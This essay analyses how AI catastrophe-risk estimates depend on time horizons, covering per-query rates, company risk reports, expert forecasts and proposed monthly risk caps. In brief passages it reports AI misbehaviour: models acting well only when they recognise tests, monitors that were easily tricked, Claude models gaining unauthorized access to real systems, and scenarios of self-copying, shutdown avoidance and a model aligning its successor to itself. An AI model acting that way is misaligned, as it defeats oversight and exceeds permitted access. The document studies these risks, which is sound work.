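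This accuracy applies to fairly common behavior. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million, but would happen about a hundred times in a billion. A deliberate search can find such failures but doesn't show how often they occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for extreme cases and then estimates their probability under a stated mix of prompts. It tested this on answers that consume excessive computing resources. Across twelve models, the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts.

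A rate per query is valid only for a particular model and mix of queries. OpenAI warns that a major product change, a new tool, a world event or even a change of season can alter how people use a model. Attackers also adapt to the model's refusals, an effect that Jones and colleagues leave for future work.

### A flaw that every copy shares

Even a correct average rate per query can give the wrong risk for a deployment. The formula for aggregate risk treats answers as independent. That is reasonable for one model whose elicitation probabilities are known, because each answer involves new random choices. But all copies of a model have the same weights, so they share any hidden flaw.

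Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that causes a catastrophe once per million queries on average, and that the model is otherwise perfectly safe. The average rate is then 1% of one in a million, or one in a hundred million per query.

| Queries in the window | Probability if queries were independent | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 0.63% |
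| 10 million | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 99.995% | 1.0% |

There is a 99% chance that the model is safe however many queries it answers, so the probability of a catastrophe can never exceed 1%. If we assumed that the risk on each query was independent, we would wrongly calculate that a catastrophe was almost certain over a billion queries.

The correct method is to calculate the risk for each possible rate and then average the risks, as with any mixture of hazard rates. Averaging the rates first never underestimates the risk, because the curve 1 − e^(−np) flattens as p increases. Using the most likely rate is a more dangerous mistake, because here that rate is zero, which would suggest no risk.

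Dividing the risk of a large deployment by its number of queries also gives a misleading estimate for a smaller one. If the risk over a billion queries is 1%, division gives one in a hundred billion per query, or 0.001% over a million. The true risk over a million queries is over 600 times as high, because most of the danger comes early.

The expected number of failures over a billion queries is ten with or without the shared flaw. If the failures are independent, there will probably be about ten, but if they come from a shared flaw, there will almost certainly be either none or about a thousand. For an event like extinction, only the first failure matters, so the shared flaw is less dangerous. But a thousand smaller disasters at once could overwhelm people who would have coped with ten.

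Testing is much more useful against a shared flaw. If the model passes five million test queries, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 1% to 0.007%, and so does the risk of a deployment of any length. This works only if the flaw shows up in tests as often as in use. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass all five million and still have the flaw. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost every time, but did so for only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones, so good behavior in replayed conversations is better evidence against this kind of flaw.

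Over several years, the number of different models may matter more than the number of queries. If a company releases a new model every two months for ten years, and each has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 45%. This is a step hazard, since each release adds risk however little people use it. If shared training methods mean that either all sixty models have the flaw or none do, the total is close to 1%. The real figure depends on how similar the models are.

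### What current risk reports cover

A deployment window, as *Safety Cases* uses the term, is a future period with an end, and regulators would have to reassess the system before extending it, as they do when they renew a nuclear plant's license. The latest reports on the most advanced AI mostly describe a recent period or a particular model instead. Anthropic published its newest Risk Report in August 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and studied the agents those companies use themselves. OpenAI announced the risk level of its GPT-6 Astra model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

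| Assessment | Period covered | How it states the risk | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Events up to July 15, 2026 | In words: "low" | A schedule of three to six months, new models |
| METR, first report | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | In words: a small rogue deployment was plausible | A planned second round |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | One model, with no calendar period | A capability level: "Critical" | New test results, serious incidents |

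None of these headline results is a probability. Anthropic's rating had been "very low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or compare it with a threshold such as 0.1%.

Ratings in words are also hard to dispute. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR could criticize the argument, but the report gave no figure for it to correct.

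The dates in these reports are mostly cutoffs for the evidence. Anthropic's August report appeared on August 14, a month after its coverage date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. A coverage date also doesn't specify how long the rating should hold. Readers who take the rating as a forecast have to choose an end date themselves, and one might assume three months while another assumes the lifetime of the model.

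METR's assessment covered one month, which had already ended when the report came out. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that a tester placed inside Anthropic found monitors that were trivial to trick, but also found the models too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage for now. How long that stays true depends on the next models, and METR planned to begin its second round within months.

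OpenAI's level describes what a model can do, so it doesn't need a time period, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. "Critical" means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The probability of harm also depends on the safeguards and on who uses the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that a few days of internal tests had led it to reassess Astra before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows for assessment after deployment and lists investigations of serious incidents among the evidence.

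An estimate can become invalid before any scheduled review if a condition it assumes stops holding. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. An estimate of the risk with filters on does not apply to those conversations. So an estimate's time window needs a list of conditions as well as an end date, and somebody has to check that the conditions hold. For an AI system, the list would include the model's version, its safeguards, the tools and permissions it has, who may use it and the largest number of queries the estimate allows for.

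### Danger before and after the window

A time window that starts on the release date leaves out earlier exposure to risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment for this omission. According to the paper, these cases tend to argue that a system is safe to release because developers can't find problems with it, and to neglect the decisions made throughout its development.

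Developers now use some of their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal system called Model 2 that it did not plan to release. Counting only customer queries would put the model's exposure at zero, even though Anthropic's staff could use it for research.

Models can also cause harm during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as such tests require, so these queries may have been more dangerous than ordinary ones. OpenAI has begun to include internal use in its estimates. It simulated the internal release of GPT-5.5 using 120,000 records of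 employees' work with agents, and according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, it later ran a similar simulation for Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as the model before it.

Other harms begin inside the window and appear after it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can stop offering the model but can't recall the copies. Other people can remove the safeguards and run the model for as long as they like, and nobody can count the queries. The developer can't end the exposure, so the risk in the first year may be only a small part of the total.

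Theft has a similar effect. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of stealing a model's weights in each month of a twelve-month window, and a theft has a 5% chance of eventually leading to a catastrophe. The chance of a theft during the window is 11.4%, so the chance that the deployment leads to a catastrophe through theft is 0.57%. If only a tenth of those catastrophes would happen before the window closes, an estimate limited to the window gives 0.06%. The system then falls below a 0.1% risk threshold, even though its total risk from theft is nearly six times that threshold.

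The definition in *Safety Cases* partly deals with this. It counts catastrophes caused by systems that "originate from" the deployment, including stolen copies, but only catastrophes that occur during the window. AI Futures Project bases its proposed cap on estimates for specific future periods, and admits that these could not easily include the effects of theft and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. The group also warns that a limit on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to do long-term safety research.

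A model can also affect its successors by writing their training data or code. A model with bad aims could pass those aims on without ever causing visible harm itself. Anthropic includes the training data of future models among the pathways in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, along with a model copying itself out of the company and a lasting rogue deployment inside it. In all three cases, the harm could come long after the original deployment ended.

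Anthropic's reports on such risks handle the delay between cause and harm by using the date of the cause. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of misaligned actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", and its report on Mythos Preview takes the same approach. An assessor can then count a theft or a corrupted training set in the period when it happens, and include the chance that it leads to catastrophe at any later time. However, a period without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the estimate was right, because the harm may come later.

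Dating a catastrophe by when its cause occurred also creates a risk of counting it twice. If one model corrupts another and the second causes a disaster, the same disaster can be counted in the first model's window by an assessor who dates it by cause and in the second model's window by one who dates it by harm. A regulator who adds up the risks of successive deployments needs every assessor to follow the same rule.

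## The time horizons behind published AI risk estimates

Company risk reports cover one developer's systems and often rate the danger in words. Surveys and forecasting panels cover AI in general and collect percentage estimates, usually of the risk by a given date. Two large panels reported results in 2026. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Geoffrey Hinton also gave a risk estimate that year in a BBC interview, according to NDTV.

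Some older studies varied the horizon. The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists its AI results. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, followed up the tournament with 22 people, half of them "concerned" about AI and half "skeptics". In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction both with and without a hundred-year limit. The last row of the table comes from the four survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne.

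| Source | Event | Condition | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, for each of 24 risks | No new safeguards | September 2025 to September 2030 | At least 10% for 18 risks, at most 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Slow AI progress | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
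| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Rapid AI progress | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | None stated | "Potentially within a decade" | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | None | By 2030, 2100 | 0.01%, 2.13% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI causes extinction | None | By 2030, 2100 | 0.0001%, 0.38% |
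| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | None | By 2100 | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (skeptics) |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | 100 years; no limit | 5%; 5% |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | None | No date in the calculation | 0.01% to 66% |

The figures from Saeri and colleagues are averages, and those from the other surveys and panels are medians.

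### Catastrophe by 2030

The MIT experts rated only the risks they knew about, such as cyberattacks or false information. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, then saw the other experts' anonymous answers and could revise their own. Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for current trends to be a guide and long enough for AI to make a sudden advance. They also asked what would happen if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Under that assumption, the highest estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%, but none of the 24 estimates was below 5%.

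The 18 risks have separate probabilities, which NDTV merged into a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by September 2030 would be at least 85%. If the catastrophes always occurred together, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

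The two 2026 panels look far apart on 2030, partly because they asked about different events. One used a threshold of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while $100 billion in losses would meet the MIT definition without any deaths. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, though AI did not cause all of those losses.

But the choice of event doesn't explain the whole difference. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The MIT experts gave 21.5% to one risk alone, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, over a slightly shorter period and with a much higher death toll. Their figure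 may be higher partly because their definition includes damage to rights and democracy, and because it is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, unlike a median. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

An estimate with a fixed end date also needs updating as time passes. By December 2026, a quarter of the MIT study's five years had passed. If dangerous capabilities had not caused a catastrophe by then, and the hazard was constant, the risk for the remaining period would be about 17%.

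Hinton's time horizon is less clear. NDTV quotes him as saying only "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which sounds more like agreement with a figure than a separate estimate. The phrase "potentially within a decade" could mean either a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, which is close to Hubinger's estimate, or a 10% chance of extinction at some point, possibly that soon.

### Do people agree more about the distant future?

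In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was a hundred times as likely as extinction caused by AI by 2030, but less than six times as likely by 2100. Over the longer horizon, it matters less whether an estimate is for catastrophe or extinction.

The time horizon made almost no difference to the estimates in the AI Impacts survey. The median was 5% with or without the hundred-year limit, and the average was 14.4% with it and 16.2% without. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls in the next century, or they may have a general sense of the danger and give much the same number whatever the period.

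Rosenberg and colleagues gave their participants far more time to think. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed more than a hundredfold apart. Their estimates were much closer on a broader question, which covered a thousand years and counted extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

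The table shows when each group expected the first of these outcomes, along with the constant hazard rate that would produce each figure.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics | Hazard per year, concerned | Hazard per year, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.035% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% | | |

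The concerned group thought this century was by far the most dangerous, while the skeptics expected more danger than the concerned group did in every later period. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics argued that robotics would lag behind and that society would adopt the technology slowly.

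Rosenberg and colleagues report totals over the thousand years of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The skeptics' column adds up to 110% because each entry is the median of a separate set of answers. Their figures for the three periods of danger add up to about 40%, the same as the concerned group's total.

The comparison with existential catastrophe changes both the event and the horizon. Broadening the event while keeping the horizon at 2100 cut the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to less than five, but widened the gap from 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the horizon to 3023 then cut the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points, so disagreement about this broad set of outcomes shrank as the horizon grew. The groups may still disagree about extinction, because a skeptic's 30% could consist mostly of futures in which people survive but are miserable.

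### Survival stories without dates

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each of four protections fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The protections are technical barriers to powerful AI, a ban on it, AI goals that leave humanity alone, and oversight that catches dangerous systems. If each has a 90% chance of working, the probability of doom is 0.01%. It rises to 6.25% if each has a 50% chance, and to about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

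The chance that a protection works depends on how long it has to last. If a ban has the same risk of failing each year and a 90% chance of lasting ten years, it has about a 0.003% chance of lasting a thousand. One person could therefore agree with optimists about the next decade and with pessimists about the next few millennia.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are considering AI risk over thousands of years, but readers may well assume a shorter period. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, AI risk estimates typically refer to extinction within the 21st century.

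If the figures cover thousands of years, each is a maximum for the risk by any earlier date. Someone who puts the long-run risk at 6.25% must put the risk by 2100 at 6.25% or less. That is below the 10% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for rapid progress, though the two figures are for different events. The pessimist's 66% could mean a risk by 2100 above or below that 10%, because nearly all of the risk might fall after 2100.

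An undated figure also leaves out the value of delay. The 66% would be the same if the protections lasted another five hundred years. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge in a footnote that people should try to delay the failure of the protections even if all of them will eventually fail.

### Converting forecasts to annual rates

Annual rates put estimates with different horizons on the same scale. The economist Matt Clancy converted the tournament's forecasts into annual rates to weigh the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers. The simplest conversion assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same risk each year. The superforecasters' 2.13% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is a cumulative hazard of 0.0215, or about 0.028% a year over the 78 years from late 2022.

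At that rate, the probability of catastrophe by the end of 2030 would be 0.23%, but the superforecasters' own forecast was 0.01%. The same method gives a 0.04% probability of extinction by 2030, which is 400 times their forecast. Matching their catastrophe forecasts requires at least two annual rates, about 0.001% until 2030 and 0.03% for the rest of the century.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the estimates imply an average annual risk for each period. If AI progress is rapid, the risk is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. If progress is slow, it is about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year from then until 2050, and 0.02% a year afterward. The institute emphasizes that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely, which is true of the estimates for 2050 and 2100,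 but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve.

The experts thought that if the smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, happened by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Converted to an annual rate, this matches a constant hazard of about 4%. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that they expect the danger to decline, even though 2035 is less than halfway through the period, because a constant hazard makes the first event more likely to come early than late.

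### A race between catastrophe and a solution

Another approach is to include time in the model itself. Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities doesn't track whether a solution arrives before the catastrophe. One analyst rebuilt the chain as a race between an AI catastrophe, an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war, and a complete solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. A simulation drew dates for these events from a survey of people interested in AI risk, then counted how often each came first over thousands of runs. Including the race lowered the estimated probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%.

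The survey's median dates were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution to alignment. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always come a few years too late. If the dates can vary, the solution sometimes comes first. Suppose catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045 or 2065, and a solution in 2050 or 2070. The solution comes five years later on average, but a quarter of the time it comes in 2050 and prevents a catastrophe in 2065. A 10% risk would then fall to 7.5%.

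The drop to 6.7% overstates the gain in safety, because in some runs another disaster happens first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all the danger, whereas real progress may be partial and may need repeating for each new system. The model assumes that advanced AI arrives by 2070 and then continues each run until one of the competing outcomes happens, so 6.7% is an eventual probability with no end date. A figure for 2050 would count only the runs in which AI catastrophe happens first, by that year.

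### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that participants had underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of that progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

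The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed more recent predictions in October 2026 and also found that most forecasters had expected too little AI progress. Some short-range forecasts have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

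How much underestimating AI progress affects a catastrophe forecast depends on how much the forecast relies on progress being slow. Suppose someone accepts the 2026 panel's estimates for 2100, which are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. If we ignore intermediate rates of progress, their overall estimate is 4%. If they raise the chance of rapid progress to 75% because of the forecasting record, their estimate doubles to 8%.

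But the record on math tests doesn't directly show how dangerous rapid progress would be. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecast for 2100 when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling their original 0.38% gives about 1.5%, half the domain experts' 3%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists.

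A good short-range record also does not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts over long horizons but not over short ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for confirming evidence when the result is less likely to embarrass them. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if those participants sincerely expected the danger to come from later systems.

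Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would reduce the disagreement between people concerned about AI risk and skeptics. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

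The catastrophe forecasts for 2030 are also hard to score, because most are so low. If 2030 passes without AI killing a tenth of humanity, a forecaster who put the risk at 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, and one who put it at 0.08% will have given it a 99.92% chance. That difference is so small that the outcome would give almost no reason to prefer one forecaster to the other.

The MIT estimates are easier to test because they are higher and there are more of them. Eighteen risks, each with at least a 10% chance, imply an expected total of at least 1.8 catastrophes by September 2030, whether or not the risks are correlated. This total counts a disaster once for each risk it falls under. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophes would be at most 15%, so seeing none by then would be a strong sign that the estimates were too high. It would be a weaker sign if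 the risks were correlated.

That test works only if no new safeguards are introduced, because the 10% figures are conditional on that. But the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If one of them does and no catastrophe occurs, the experts may have overestimated the danger, or the restriction may have helped to prevent a catastrophe.

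## Setting risk limits, per period or in total

A probability of catastrophe only restricts what people do once it is part of a rule. The rule has to specify the event, the unit of exposure, the highest acceptable probability per unit, who makes the estimate, and what happens if the estimate exceeds the limit.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts on AI to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that a company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before release (1.49). They were unsure whether the threshold should be a strict rule that blocks release (exactly 0), mainly because they don't trust current methods of estimating risk.

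### Limits per hour and per year

Older industries have numerical limits on risk, usually per unit of operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance per flight hour of a "catastrophic failure condition", roughly a fault that would bring the aircraft down. In nuclear power the unit is the reactor-year, one reactor running for one year. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US operators must show that the chance per reactor-year is below one in 10,000 for serious damage to the reactor core and below one in a million for a large release of radiation. France has a stricter limit for core damage. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

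These limits do not cap the total risk. If a country runs 100 reactors exactly at the American limits for a century, it accumulates 10,000 reactor-years, with a 63% chance of at least one damaged core and a 1% chance of a large release. An airline fleet that flies 100 million hours a year at the aviation limit has a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophic failure each year.

Regulators can accept this because a country survives a damaged reactor or a crashed airliner and can tighten the rules afterward. Many safety rules began that way. The United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. No one could correct the rules after extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the total risk matters much more when setting limits on those outcomes.

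### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project derives its example cap of 1% existential risk per company per month from a total risk. The group expects a 40% chance of irreversible AI takeover to remain under regulation, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Three companies operating for the eighteen months of the takeoff make 54 company-months, and dividing 0.511 by 54 gives 0.95% per company per month, or roughly 1%. Conversely, a 1% risk in each of the 54 company-months gives a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%.

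The same monthly limit permits very different totals if the number of companies or the length of the period changes:

| Companies | Period | Company-months | Probability of takeover if each month carries 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 12 | 11% |
| 3 | 18 months | 54 | 42% |
| 3 | 30 months | 90 | 60% |
| 1 | 10 years | 120 | 70% |
| 10 | 18 months | 180 | 84% |
| 3 | 10 years | 360 | 97% |

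The thirty-month row shows a weakness in the example. The example assumes a takeoff of eighteen months, its length at full speed, but the regulation is meant to slow the takeoff down. If regulation stretched it to thirty months, the three companies would each have to average 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. The group adds that the early months may be safer than the later ones, so the legal maximum would have to be above the average. If the maximum were 2% and each company used all of it for eighteen months, the total would be 66%.

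The group itself calls the threshold "enormously high". A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about one in 73,000 an hour. That is some 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an event far worse than a plane crash. But the group thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve when AI is changing so fast. It suggests starting from the risk level the United States could reach alone if China did not regulate, then adjusting the limit as China's behavior becomes clearer. So the group offers 1% as an estimate of what is feasible and doesn't claim the risk is acceptable.

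### Reasons to limit risk by the month

A short period matches what people can control. The staff of an AI company can change next month's training run, safeguards and number of running copies. They have little power over the risk in 2080, and a rule holding them responsible for it would be hard to enforce. Assessors also know more about next month than about 2080. The AI Futures Project would place several outside assessors in each company, give them the same access as employees, and average their estimates using the same weights for every company.

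Dated limits also separate urgent dangers from distant ones. Suppose two systems each have a 10% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe, but all of one system's risk falls in the next twelve months and all of the other's falls after 2100. A regulator should deal with the first system today and can spend years studying the second, but couldn't tell this from the eventual probabilities alone.

A limit that expires can also be revised. Nuclear operators in the United States have to update their safety analysis when new information appears, and they have to apply to extend their licenses. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed likewise wanted AI systems checked at regular intervals (1.41) and with each new version (1.30), as well as before release (1.46).

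A monthly risk limit may also lead to better choices than a simple slowdown. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself instead of to humans, slowing down helps, but withdrawing the model helps more. Under a risk limit, withdrawing the model lowers the company's estimated risk and leaves room under the limit for other work. The AI Futures Project also expects a limit would make companies willing to agree on safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient.

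### What a monthly limit can miss

The table shows how small monthly risks can add up to a large one. A company that runs a 0.9% risk every month is always within the limit, but over five years its total risk is 42%. A daily cap of 0.03% would permit about the same total. Regulators can add up the risks themselves, and the group did derive its monthly figure from a total, but that total holds only if somebody also limits the number of companies and renewals.

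A monthly limit can forbid the safer of two plans. Suppose the company running at 0.9% a month could switch to a much safer design, which would carry a 3% risk in the first month and 0.1% a month afterward. Over five years, switching would carry an 8.6% risk instead of 42%, but the limit would forbid it because of the first month. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise argue for accepting more near-term risk from faster growth to lower the total. A regulator could grant an exception for the first month, but it would then have to estimate the later risk, which the monthly limit was meant to avoid.

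Companies can also postpone danger until after the period. The AI Futures Project warns that during a temporary pause on training, companies might generate training data to use once the pause ends. Under a longer international agreement, unused computing power could pile up and make the takeoff very fast if the agreement collapsed. The group calls this "dry tinder". Each month of such an agreement might look safe while the later danger grew. Monthly reassessment helps only if the company can still turn back when it recognizes the danger, and it doesn't address stolen model weights or other harms that outlast the period.

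Delaying a model can also lower the risk for a given period without making the model any safer. Suppose a company's next model will bring a hazard of 1% a month whenever it arrives. If the company postpones the model by a year, its risk for the coming year falls from 11% to zero. The delay is still worthwhile if people use the year well, and even if they don't, billions of people go on living for that year. But the one-year figure is zero whether the company spent the time making the model safer or only waited, and in Gan's model a slower advance without any learning raises the total risk.

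Long-term safety research has the opposite problem, because companies pay for it now and most of its benefit comes after the assessment. The AI Futures Project concedes this and separately proposes a partial fix. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and publish nearly all the code and results. The regulator would not have to judge what counts as safety research, because a company that used this computing power to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The drawback is that companies may keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant.

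All of this assumes honest estimates. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). If each company assesses its risk at 1% a month but the true risk is 2%, the total risk from three companies over eighteen months is 66% instead of 42%. A limit on the total would have the same weakness, and it would require estimates further into the future.

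### Thorstad's billion years

Confusing risk per period with total risk can also distort how much a reduction in risk seems to be worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives. He supposed that humanity could stay on Earth for another billion years at a population of one billion, which makes about 10¹⁶ future lives. Multiplying that by the reduction in risk, 10⁻⁸, gives 10⁸ lives.

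Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction in total risk only looks tiny, because it would require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, r, kept up by every later generation. To save all 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. For even a one in 100 million chance of that, r can be at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who work on existential risk put the figure for this century at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times as high.

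Thorstad concludes that it is more useful to ask what a reduction in this century's risk is worth if the later risk stays the same. Let v be the number of lives in each century and f the amount by which we lower this century's risk. The expected gain is then

v × f / r

because a world with a constant risk of r per century can expect to gain v/r lives by getting through this one. With a billion lives per century, a reduction of 10⁻⁸ and a risk of 20% per century, the gain is 50 lives instead of 100 million.

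The same correction can change a spending decision. Thorstad examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. At the highest risk they considered, each year of life saved cost about 13 cents. If the spending affects only this century's risk, and the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, the cost rises to $250, which is above Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

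Thorstad concludes, counterintuitively, that people who expect every century to be very dangerous have less reason to value a reduction in this century's risk, because the gain falls as r rises. Someone who puts r at 1% should value the same reduction at 1,000 lives. Toby Ord agrees, and had already made the same point in *The Precipice*.

But Ord rejected the main charge in a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replying that people who lower this century's risk don't also have to make later centuries safe. He said Bostrom's calculation requires only some chance, say one in a million, that later risk will fall low enough for other reasons. He thinks such low risk is possible because the nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years.

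The numbers show how much depends on that chance. The table gives the value of lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ under different assumptions about what follows:

| Later centuries | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 20% risk in every century | 50 lives |
| The same, but with a one in a million chance of lasting the full billion years | 150 lives |
| The same, but with a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years | 1 million lives |
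| Certain to last the full billion years | 100 million lives |

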